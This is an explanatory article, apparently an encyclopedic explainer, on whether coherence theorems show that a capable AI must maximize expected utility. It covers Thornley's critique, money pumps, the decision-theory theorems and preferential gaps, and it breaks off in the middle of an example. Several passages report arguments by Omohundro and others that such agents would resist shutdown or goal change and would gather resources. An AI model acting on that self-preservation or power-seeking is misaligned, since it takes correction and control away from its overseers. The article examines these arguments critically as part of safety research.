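# The "no coherence theorems" dispute: must a capable AI maximize expected utility?

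## What was the argument that advanced AI must maximize expected utility?

The "no coherence theorems" dispute is a disagreement among philosophers and AI safety researchers over whether a sufficiently capable AI has to behave as if it maximizes expected utility, the central quantity in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. It began on February 20, 2023, when Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, published "There are no coherence theorems" on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. He wrote the post during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. For about fifteen years, people worried about AI had cited theorems as showing that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to throw away things it values. Thornley claimed that no theorem shows this. If he is right, one of the more general reasons for expecting trouble from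 advanced AI gets weaker. People had used those theorems to argue, before anyone knew how advanced AI systems would work inside, that the systems would pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

### Expected utility and the money pump

Decision theorists call a set of possible outcomes, with a probability for each, a lottery (or a prospect). Leaving the house without an umbrella is a lottery over staying dry and getting soaked. Suppose a walker gives a utility of 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 8 to a walk with an umbrella, and 0 to a soaking. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With a 30% chance of rain, going without an umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 8 whatever the weather, so an expected utility maximizer takes it. With a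 10% chance of rain, going without has an expected utility of 9, so the maximizer leaves the umbrella at home.

Five million dollars needn't be worth five times as much to someone as one million, so utilities can differ from dollar amounts. Only their relative spacing matters, so the walker could double all three numbers, or add a million to each, and still make the same choices. The walker doesn't need to have any numbers in mind, either. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) imagined a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. The administrator pays $10,000 for hygiene training that should save a hundred lives, and turns down a $1,000,000 liver transplant that would save one. If the budget is saving as many lives as it can, an observer can find some price per life, say $500,000, that fits all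 the choices, though very large or indivisible options complicate this a little. The administrator may think it taboo to put a price on a life and never do so. Similarly, an agent is *representable* as maximizing expected utility if it chooses as if by some utility function and some probabilities, whatever goes on inside it.

The theory starts from preferences. An agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when it wants X more. It is indifferent between them, written X ∼ Y, when it wants both exactly equally. It weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when either of these holds.

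Some courses of action look bad almost regardless of what one wants. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than if she hadn't traded at all. This is a worse result however much she likes oranges relative to apples, so long as she likes apples at all. Her trading is a dominated strategy, which means a course of choices that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

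A money pump is a series of trades, known in advance, that leaves an agent worse off by its own preferences. The basic one works on circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and has a slice of mushroom and a hundred pennies. They pay a penny to swap the mushroom for pineapple, then swap the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom at no charge. They now have the slice they started with and 99 pennies, and after a hundred rounds they have no pennies left. The pump is called *forcing* because at each step the person is offered something they strictly prefer to what they have, so their preferences require them to trade. For anyone who doubts that losing pennies to another person is a real loss, the example also works with the time spent trading as the loss.

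### The four axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. Below, pX + (1−p)Z stands for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, and p and q are strictly between 0 and 1.

- *Completeness.* For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
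- *Transitivity.* If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Independence.* If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for every Z and every p. Mixing the same third possibility into both options doesn't reverse the preference.
- *Continuity.* If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are a p and a q such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. A small enough risk of the worst option doesn't spoil the best one, and a small enough chance of the best doesn't redeem the worst.

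Money pumps are used to argue that an agent should satisfy the four axioms, none of which is itself about losses or exploitation. The pizza eater violates Transitivity by preferring mushroom to onion and onion to pineapple, but pineapple to mushroom. The argument for changing these preferences is that the eater loses pennies by trading on them.

Yudkowsky built a similar pump for Independence from the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that people make in experiments. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second choice is the first with a coin flip added before it. On heads the person gets nothing, and on tails they face the first choice. By Independence, someone who prefers the certain $1 million should also prefer the 50% chance of $1 million.

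Someone could extract money from such a person using a switch that starts at A, the certain million, and can be moved to B, the gamble. Before the coin falls, the person will pay a penny to move the switch to B. If it lands tails, they face the original choice and will pay another penny to move the switch back to A. They end up two cents worse off on tails, and one cent worse off on heads, than if they had left the switch alone.

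### Two ways of not having a preference

An agent that sometimes takes one of two options and sometimes the other isn't necessarily indifferent between them, because indifference is only one of two ways to lack a preference. Thornley's post depends on this distinction. Without it, completeness can seem to hold automatically, since an agent offered two options will take one, and varying choices would presumably show indifference.

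A normal agent is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. Adding a bill to the first pot makes the agent prefer that pot, and removing one instead makes the agent prefer the second. Any improvement to either pot, however small, is enough to break the agent's indifference.

Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may again have no preference. They would certainly prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but they may still not prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, a lack of preference between two options that remains when one of them is slightly improved, and writes it A ∥ B.

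No utility function can represent a preferential gap. Suppose some function u did. The owner prefers neither the egg nor the album, so u(egg) would have to equal u(album). The owner prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, so u(egg + $1) would have to be larger than u(egg), and therefore larger than u(album). The owner would then prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, but by hypothesis doesn't. An agent with a single preferential gap therefore violates Completeness and can't be represented as maximizing expected utility. An observer who saw the owner choose once between the egg and the album, perhaps by tossing a coin, couldn't tell whether the owner had a gap or was indifferent. To tell the difference, the observer would need to know whether the owner prefers the egg with a dollar to the album, as an indifferent owner would.

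### The coherence argument

With these terms in place, the argument that Thornley attacked is short:

1. There are coherence theorems, which state that an agent that is not representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

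People who gave the argument usually went on to suggest that an expected utility maximizer will look goal-directed, meaning that it steers toward certain outcomes across a wide range of circumstances. They argued that it will tend to acquire power, because most goals are easier to reach with more money, energy or influence. It will also tend to resist being switched off or given different goals, because either would make it less able to bring about what it now wants. Each of these further claims needs its own support. The first part of the argument was attractive because it seemed to apply to any capable agent, whether it was built with neural networks or a method not yet invented.

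Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, appears to have been the first to apply the argument to AI. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro argued that systems that could rewrite themselves would converge on an architecture drawn from von Neumann's work in economics, and would show four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Thornley later found mistakes in the paper's derivation of the expected utility theorem. A shorter paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, followed in November 2007 and appeared in a conference volume in 2008. In it, Omohundro defined a "drive" as a tendency that will be present in an advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

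In a talk that same month, Omohundro stated the theorem in terms of loss: an agent that doesn't choose by some utility function and some probabilities "will be vulnerable to losing resources with no benefit to itself." His example was a system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives around the bay burning gasoline. He also noted that the theorem requires all outcomes to be comparable, the assumption that would matter most fifteen years later. He thought this reasonable because the system might face a choice between any two outcomes: "It has to make a choice!" But the owner who chooses between the egg and the album by tossing a coin still has a preferential gap.

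In a March 2008 conference talk, whose transcript was published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would be more rational than people are. Markets and natural selection, he said, correct only the irrationalities that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving system examining its own design would consider every vulnerability it might have. It would have an incentive to remove them all, provided this didn't take too many resources. He then argued that such a system could be dangerous even with a harmless goal. A chess-playing robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so by its own values it should act strongly to prevent that. It should also want more space, time, free energy and matter, since these help with nearly any goal, and its goal of playing chess doesn't include caring whom it hurts in getting them.

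Ten years later, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appealed to a family of theorems, whereas Omohundro had relied on one expected utility theorem. Yudkowsky wrote the essay with the hospital administrator and the pizza for Arbital, an explanatory website. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* page defines the family loosely, as theorems showing that some penalty follows unless an agent's beliefs or behavior can be viewed as consistent in some way. Yudkowsky described them as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure." That structure was expected utility, and he thought no competing account of decision had a comparable convergence of theorems supporting it.

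The essay is more careful than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky allowed that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. His claim about a powerful AI was mostly about how it would look to people. If humans can't catch it wasting what it wants, it will look coherent to them, even if it is incoherent in ways they can't detect. He also conceded in a footnote that "nothing we're walking through here is really a coherence theorem per se." His demonstrations were intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist. Readers who wanted a proof that avoiding dominated strategies leads to expected utility had to look in the theorems he cited, above all Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he said he didn't know how to reduce to a simple demonstration.

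The pizza example assumes completeness without arguing for it. Yudkowsky remarks that at least six consistent orderings of three toppings would keep the eater from paying to go in circles, and a footnote adds that there are more if the eater can be exactly indifferent between two toppings. Counting ties, there are 13 ways to rank three toppings. But there are 29 transitive weak-preference relations on three toppings, and the other 16 leave at least one pair unranked. None of those 16 contains a circle of strict preferences, so the penny trick doesn't work on them. The trick is a good argument against circular preferences, but it gives no reason to rank every pair of toppings.

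### The objections before 2023

Many people doubted the coherence argument before Thornley did. The AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page lists several skeptical posts from 2018 and 2019. Rohin Shah argued that coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior. Richard Ngo argued that coherent behavior in the real world is an incoherent concept, and Wei Dai argued that sufficiently optimized agents might fail to appear coherent in three ways.

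Shah's objection got the most attention. He pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so learning that an AI maximizes one doesn't rule out any behavior. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called this technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between the axioms and goal-directedness.

The fullest reply to Shah came from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Grace made two points in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). The first is that coherence can change how likely a behavior is, even if it makes no behavior impossible.

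Grace also argues that a system can look coherent from outside and still have a reason to change. She describes an assistant bot that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off for agreeing that the user will come only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at first, and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could explain this by supposing that the bot wanted exactly that sequence of deals. But if the bot actually values gym memberships, better memberships and money, and weighs them differently from one deal to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Grace compares this to two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily sitting together; in the other, one partner wants to go to the mountains, the other wants to go to the sea, and neither will give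 way. Neither car is moving, but they probably won't both stay parked.

Grace takes the coherence arguments to describe an incentive toward coherence, which can act on the agent itself, on the people or selection processes that produce it, or through competition with more coherent rivals. She guessed that the incentive also favors goal-directedness, because an agent that stops working against itself wastes less and has more effect on the world. She also thought that a system that starts out caring about ordinary things like money or clicks is more likely to end up pursuing them more shrewdly than to end up valuing one exact sequence of movements.

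She didn't know how strong this force is, and pointed out that humans still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years under its influence. It might not act at all on a system with nothing like preferences. In a footnote, she doubted whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. These limits seem fair, and they leave her with a modest conclusion that is hard to object to: if incoherence makes an agent lose something it cares about, there is some pressure to remove the incoherence.

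Most of this argument was about what follows from the coherence theorems. Shah questioned the step from expected utility to goals, Grace defended a probabilistic version of it, and Dai doubted whether optimization makes agents coherent. The premise that the theorems exist went unchallenged, though John Wentworth's 2019 post "Why Subagents?" had already made a case for agents with incomplete preferences.

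One of Grace's examples shows how much depended on that premise. To illustrate reform, she imagines a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball, and supposes that it would settle on valuing a red ball at exactly twelve. If the creature likes blue balls, it can't be strictly indifferent across that range, because having to give up one more blue ball would then be enough to make it refuse. It has a preferential gap instead. Grace counted the gap as an incoherence and expected the pressure for coherence to close it. That expectation is reasonable only if the gap leaves the creature worse off, and Grace, like nearly everyone else in the discussion, relied on the theorems to show that it does.

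## What do the cited theorems say?

To support the first premise of the coherence argument, a theorem has to show that any agent that isn't representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation, even if that situation never comes up. Thornley looked up the results that people had called coherence theorems and found none that shows this. Some have nothing to do with dominated strategies. Others do, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs or apply only to agents whose preferences are already complete.

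In the table, a degree of belief is how confident an agent is in something, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion | Dominated strategies? | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms | Some utility function represents them by expected utility | No | Preferences |
| Savage | Preferences over acts are complete and transitive, and satisfy further axioms | Some probabilities and utilities represent them | No | Preferences, and beliefs through them |
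| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions are complete and transitive, and satisfy further axioms | Some probabilities and utilities represent them | No | Preferences, and beliefs through them |
| Dutch book, for probabilities | The agent bets at odds that match its degrees of belief | A sure loss is possible exactly when those degrees break the rules of probability | Yes, as sure losses | Beliefs |
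| Dutch book, for updating | The agent also commits in advance to a rule for revising its beliefs | A sure loss is possible exactly when the rule departs from conditionalization | Yes, as sure losses | Beliefs |
| Cox | Degrees of belief are numbers that combine in certain ways | They are probabilities, perhaps on another scale | No | Beliefs |
| Complete class | Every policy has a numerical payoff in each state of the world | Undominated policies are those that maximize expected payoff for some probabilities | Yes | Choices among policies, for an agent with complete preferences |

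### Theorems that represent preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if a utility function represents them. It doesn't mention trades, bets or losses. If an agent has a preferential gap, no utility function represents its preferences, but nothing follows about what the agent will lose. *Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia article, divides the case for expected utility from theorems of this kind into three steps. Advocates first lay down axioms, then argue that rationality requires them. The third step, the only mathematical one, is to prove that anyone who satisfies the axioms has preferences that fit some probabilities and utilities.

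The statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem in 1954 without taking the probabilities as given. His agent has preferences over acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. For example, going out without an umbrella leads to a soaking if it rains and a dry walk if it doesn't. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely, and Savage could recover a full set of probabilities from enough comparisons like this. The agent needs a great many preferences, including some about acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leaves the walker soaked only if it stays dry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that essentially the same result needs only two distinct acts that each have the same outcome in every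 state.

Thornley describes Savage's theorem as an "if and only if", like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. This is slightly too strong, because Savage's axioms guarantee that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but an agent can maximize expected utility without satisfying all of them. One axiom requires that the agent can divide the world into events as improbable as it likes. An agent that thinks only about whether one coin lands heads or tails can't do this, but it can still maximize expected utility. So violating one of Savage's axioms doesn't show that an agent isn't a maximizer, let alone that it will lose anything.

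In the theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. "I go for a walk" is a proposition that the agent can make true, and it is as desirable as the average of the ways it might turn out, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B can't both be true, then

Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

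where P is probability and Des is desirability. Bolker assumed that the agent can always divide a proposition into more specific ones. Even then, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out, the agent's preferences don't determine a single probability function. Some critics also object that the theory gives agents probabilities for their own acts. None of this concerns dominated strategies.

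All three theorems assume Completeness, and specialists disagree about whether rationality requires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry reports that many reject this requirement because they think rationality governs the judgments someone makes but doesn't oblige them to make any particular one. According to the same entry, most decision theorists require only that someone could fill in their missing preferences without violating the other requirements. The owner of the egg and the album meets this weaker requirement, because ranking either one first would fit the rest of their preferences. But until they rank the two, their preferences are incomplete and the theorems don't apply to them.

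### Betting on beliefs

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. They consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and get back $1 either way. The Dutch book theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments*, generalizes this example. If someone's betting odds break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955: if the odds obey the rules, no such set exists, given some limits on the bets allowed.

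The word "coherent" comes from the Dutch book theorem. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the approach, called degrees of belief coherent if no Dutch book exists against them. In his sense, this is the original coherence theorem, so critics had a point when they complained that Thornley's title seemed to deny well-known mathematics. Thornley doesn't deny the theorem, but he does deny that it implies the conclusion people in AI safety drew from it.

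Suppose the owner of the egg and the album has degrees of belief that obey every rule of probability, and revises them perfectly as evidence comes in. Nobody can make a Dutch book against the owner, who still has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, so no utility function represents the owner's preferences. The theorem allows this because all of its bets pay in a single currency, which the owner values without difficulty.

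The theorem can't be used to derive expected utility for money bets either. An older edition of the same encyclopedia entry notes that the argument already assumes people should judge a bet fair when its expected value is zero. Someone who doubts that bets should be judged by expected value therefore has a reason to reject the step from their beliefs to the prices they should pay.

A second Dutch book argument, which the philosopher David Lewis devised, concerns how people change their minds. Conditionalization is the rule that after learning E, one should be as confident in A as one previously was in A on the supposition that E is true. Suppose someone thinks E is 50% likely, and A is 80% likely if E is true, but plans to be only 60% confident in A after learning E. A bookmaker can sell them three bets, each at a price they consider fair:

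- $1 if A and E are both true, for 40 cents
- 80 cents if E is false, for 40 cents
- 20 cents if E is true, for 10 cents

They have spent 90 cents. If E turns out false, they collect 80 cents and lose 10. If E turns out true, they collect 20 cents and then sell their ticket on A back for 60 cents, because they are now only 60% confident in A. That comes to 80 cents, so they again lose 10.

The argument covers fewer cases than Thornley's summary suggests. He describes it as showing that an agent will accept a losing set of bets if and only if it updates by some rule other than conditionalization. But the bookmaker chose the bets by relying on advance knowledge that the person would end up at 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a bookmaker can't exploit someone who has no fixed plan and simply finds, on learning E, that they are less confident than they expected. The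 possible pieces of evidence must also be mutually exclusive and cover every case. When they overlap, a bookmaker can sometimes make a Dutch book against a person who does conditionalize. These limits strengthen Thornley's case, because they leave the theorem further from a general result about agents.

Cox's theorem, which the physicist Richard Cox published in the 1940s, doesn't involve bets. Cox represented confidence in a proposition by a number and required these numbers to combine sensibly. For instance, confidence in "not A" should depend only on confidence in A. According to Thornley's summary, degrees of belief that satisfy such axioms have the same structure as probabilities. The theorem doesn't involve preferences, so it can't show that an agent will lose something it wants. Cox's assumption that a single number can represent confidence is roughly equivalent to assuming Completeness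 for beliefs, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to someone who can't say whether a war or a drought is more likely and isn't equally confident in both.

### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs, because it is about dominated strategies and its conclusion is about maximizing an expected value. Yudkowsky named two theorems, this one and Cox's, when he distinguished his informal demonstrations from the real mathematics.

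Wald's theorem concerns policies, which tell the agent what to do after each thing it might observe. For example, the walker gives a utility of 8 to a walk with an umbrella, 10 to a dry walk without one, and 0 to a soaking, and can check a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. If they carry the umbrella only when the forecast is for rain, their average utility is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 if it rains and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 if it doesn't. We can write this policy's results as the pair (6.4, 9.6). Always carrying the umbrella gives (8, 8), and never carrying it gives (0, 10). Carrying it only when the forecast is for dry weather gives (1.6, 8.4). That policy is dominated, because following the forecast gives a higher average utility in both kinds of weather.

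Pairs like these can be compared without using the forecast. Suppose there are two states of the world and three options, which pay (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1). Neither of the first two options dominates (1, 1), because each does worse in one of the states. But the agent could toss a fair coin to choose between them. This pays 2 on average in either state, so the mixture, (2, 2), dominates (1, 1).

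There are also no probabilities for the two states that would give (1, 1) the highest expected payoff. If the first state has probability p, the options have expected payoffs of 4p, 4(1 − p) and 1. Whatever p is, either 4p or 4(1 − p) is at least 2.

If (3, 3) replaces (1, 1), the new option is undominated, because no option or mixture of options does at least as well in both states and better in one. With equal probabilities, (3, 3) has an expected payoff of 3, while each of the others has 2. It is also a best choice for any other p from 1/4 to 3/4. The theorem guarantees that some probabilities make an undominated option a best choice, but it doesn't identify one set as the agent's real beliefs.

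Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves the two-state case with a picture. Each option is plotted as a point, with its payoff in the first state on the horizontal axis and its payoff in the second state on the vertical axis. Mixing two options gives a point on the line between them, so the available points fill a triangle with corners at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3). A point dominates (3, 3) if it lies directly above it, directly to the right of it, or both above and to the right. The triangle contains no such point, so a straight line through (3, 3), such as x + y = 6, can separate the triangle from the dominating points. Scaling the line's two coefficients so that they add up to 1 gives each state a probability of 1/2. With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

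Rougier's general theorem is that, for any finite number of states, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected payoff for some probabilities that are all greater than zero. (He writes it in terms of minimizing losses, which only reverses the signs.) Thornley gives the same version. It holds when the agent mixes a finite number of options, as in the triangle, but needs a small change when the available points have a curved edge. If they form a disc, the highest point is undominated because no other point has as high a payoff in the second state, but only someone certain of the second state would consider it best. Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, states that an undominated policy maximizes expected payoff for some probabilities, without requiring them all to be positive, and that version covers the disc. The difference doesn't affect the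 dispute about AI.

Chaganty's decision problem includes a real-valued function that gives every option a number in each state, and Rougier's includes a numerical loss for every action in every state. Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they're equal. And if x is at least y, and y is at least z, then x is at least z. So assuming that payoffs are numbers already guarantees Completeness and Transitivity for the agent's preferences within each state.

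Suppose instead that one option gives the agent the Fabergé egg in the first state and another gives it the wedding album. No numbers can represent the gap between them, so there are no pairs of numbers to plot. In the comments under his post, Thornley explains that without Completeness there's no utility function, so no list of numbers represents the agent's policy. Without that list there's no equation for the line or plane, and therefore no probabilities. He was answering a critic who compared him to someone saying that the theorem doesn't apply to a rock because a rock has no preferences. Thornley replied that one can treat a rock as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. His own example was an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" that strictly prefers A to a slightly worse version of A but has a gap between each of these and B.

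The theorem assumes even more than Thornley claims. The coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) gives the agent either 4 or 0 in each state, and it counts as 2 only because the theorem values a lottery at its average. If the payoffs were dollars, a cautious person might well prefer a certain dollar to an even chance of four, and wouldn't regard (1, 1) as dominated. So the numbers must already be utilities of the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from all four axioms. The theorem also needs the mixtures. If the agent can choose only among the three original options, neither of the others dominates (1, 1), yet no probabilities make it best. Wald added a way to get probabilities for the states of the world, for an agent that already maximizes expected utility when it knows the odds. That's an important result in statistics, but it doesn't explain why an agent should have a utility function.

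Rougier also warns that knowing a policy is dominated doesn't tell anyone which policy is better. Charles Stein showed that a standard method of estimating several averages at once is dominated under a common measure of error. Rougier notes that the underlying method, maximum likelihood, is still the leading one in large areas of applied statistics. Statisticians can defend using a dominated rule by saying they don't know which rule dominates it. This fits Yudkowsky's concession that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and it means that even the coherence argument's second premise, that advanced agents won't pursue dominated strategies, is an idealization.

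### Omohundro's derivation

Omohundro tried in 2007 to prove what the coherence argument needs, which these theorems were not meant to do. He promised the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms." Thornley finds two mistakes in the attempt, either of which would invalidate it.

First, Omohundro ignores Completeness and so confuses acyclic preferences with transitive ones. Preferences are acyclic if they contain no circle, such as preferring onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Someone who prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom can avoid the circle by not preferring mushroom to onion. Transitivity also requires them to prefer onion to mushroom.

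An agent can avoid the circle and still violate Transitivity in two ways. First, it can be indifferent between onion and mushroom, so that it prefers a mushroom slice with a penny on top to an onion slice. If the penny is too small to make up for the difference between pineapple and mushroom, the circle returns, because mushroom with a penny beats onion, onion beats pineapple, and pineapple beats mushroom with a penny. Someone can then exploit the agent in the usual way. Second, the agent can have a preferential gap between onion and mushroom, in which case the penny makes no difference and there is still no circle. A pump against circles can therefore support Transitivity as long as the agent can't have gaps, so the argument needs Completeness first.

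Thornley adds that Omohundro treats any transitive relation as a total order, which ranks every pair. The 16 transitive relations on three toppings that leave a pair unranked are counterexamples. This mistake alone defeats Omohundro's argument, because an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility only if its preferences are complete.

The second mistake is to ignore Continuity. According to Thornley, Omohundro's argument about lotteries is too brief to follow in detail, and Omohundro describes it as a simpler version of a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green. But Green assumed all of the axioms except Independence, of which he claimed to offer "only a qualified bolstering." Anyone who uses Green's argument therefore still needs separate support for Continuity.

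An agent that violates Continuity can be a counterexample to the coherence argument's first premise without having any preference gaps. One example is an agent that cares first about the expected number of lives it saves and considers money only to break exact ties. It prefers saving a patient and keeping a dollar to just saving the patient, and it prefers either to letting the patient die. Continuity requires it to accept some small enough risk of the patient's death in exchange for the dollar. The agent won't accept any such risk, however small, so no ordinary utility function represents its preferences. But those preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy Independence. If the agent always picks the cheapest of the plans that save the most lives in expectation, it will never pick a plan that's worse in one respect and better in none.

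An agent like this pursues its first goal as single-mindedly as any expected utility maximizer, and would have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. One commenter pointed out that a sequence of utilities in order of priority can represent such preferences, with later ones mattering only if the earlier ones tie. So the failure of Continuity shows that the premise is false as usually stated, but weakening the premise to allow for this failure would keep most of the argument. Allowing for failures of Completeness would weaken the argument much more, since the premise would then include agents that don't rank all of their options.

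### Why money pumps don't fill the hole

If no theorem shows that a capable agent must maximize expected utility, the obvious fallback is to argue for the axioms one at a time with money pumps. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson does this in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He claims to have compelling pumps against violations of Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but not Continuity. He aims to show that rationality requires the axioms, whereas the coherence argument depends on the prediction that advanced AI will satisfy them. One can accept his claim about rationality and still doubt that prediction.

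Money-pump arguments also depend on more than mathematics. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) breaks each Dutch book argument into three premises, of which only the second is a theorem, and money-pump arguments are similar. It's easy to prove that someone who makes a certain series of trades ends up with less money. Whether an agent with certain preferences would make those trades depends on how it chooses, what it knows about future offers, and whether it remembers what it has already turned down, so the argument needs assumptions about all of these.

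One of Thornley's commenters tried to construct a coherence theorem on the spot by combining money pumps with the complete class theorem. To establish Completeness, the commenter proposed swapping any two goods the agent couldn't compare, in whichever direction would help drain its money. The commenter didn't expect the agent to object, since it had no preference either way. But an agent with no preference between two goods can also decline to swap them. With the missing assumption added, one could prove that an agent with incomplete preferences will suffer a loss if it accepts every swap between goods it can't compare. That theorem wouldn't apply to every agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility, because some of them don't accept every such swap.

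The pumps for the other axioms have the same problem. Thornley reports that Gustafsson says, in a footnote on the third page of the book, that its pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. The switch from the Allais paradox shows why the pump for Independence needs this assumption. The person in that example paid the first penny, before the coin fell, because they preferred a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If they had a preferential gap between these lotteries, they would still violate Independence, since they prefer the certain million to the gamble once the coin has landed tails. But they would have no reason to pay the first penny, so the pump couldn't start.

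Transitivity is more contested. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson considers someone who can't say whether a career in law is at least as good as a career as a clarinetist, or the reverse. The person's preferences could be interpreted as incomplete, or as complete but indeterminate, meaning that there's no fact about which of the possible rankings the person has, much as there may be no fact about exactly when a hill becomes a mountain. Gustafsson argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences, but works if rationality requires complete preferences and permits them to be indeterminate.

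In another exchange under Thornley's post, a commenter considered an agent with incomplete preferences that violate Transitivity. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It is first offered a choice between A and C. If it takes C, it can then pay a penny to trade up to B and another penny to trade up to A. It ends up with A but is two pennies poorer, when it could have had A for free. Thornley replied that an agent that knows about these offers in advance will see that choosing C means getting A minus two pennies, so it will choose A immediately.

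The commenter then added a charge of one penny for choosing A at the start. The agent will pay it, since losing one penny is better than losing two. But if the later trades weren't on offer, the agent would sometimes take C for free, so it seems to be paying a penny to avoid having more options. Thornley agreed that this is weird and was inclined to call it irrational, but he said the agent never ends up with anything it likes less than another outcome it could have had. That seems right. The behavior is strange enough to give a designer some reason to want transitive preferences, but it isn't a dominated strategy, which is what the coherence argument is about.

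Thornley made a larger concession in the same exchange. He had become less confident that one should assume an AI knows in advance which trades it will be offered. Without that assumption, the commenter's pump seems to work, and Thornley allowed that there may be some reason after all to expect transitive preferences in advanced AI. He considered this a side issue, and it doesn't affect his main claim, because an agent can have transitive preferences and still have a gap between the egg and the album. He also suspects that older and less careful pumps for the other axioms fail without Completeness, but his claim about Completeness doesn't depend on that. To argue from avoiding losses to maximizing expected utility, someone would have to show that the gap itself leads to a loss.

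## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be led into a sure loss?

The owner of the Fabergé egg can lose a dollar and gain nothing by accepting two trades, though the owner's preferences don't require accepting both. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this kind of case in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* as the Single-Souring Money Pump. Souring an option means making it slightly worse in some way the agent cares about, here by taking away a dollar.

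### The egg, the album and the dollar

Suppose the owner has the egg, a dealer has the album, and the owner knows in advance which trades the dealer will offer. Philosophers draw a problem like this as a tree, with a node at each point where the agent has to choose.

- *Node 1.* The owner can keep the egg, in which case the dealer leaves, or swap it for the album.
- *Node 2.* An owner who swapped can keep the album, or pay a dollar to swap it back for the egg.

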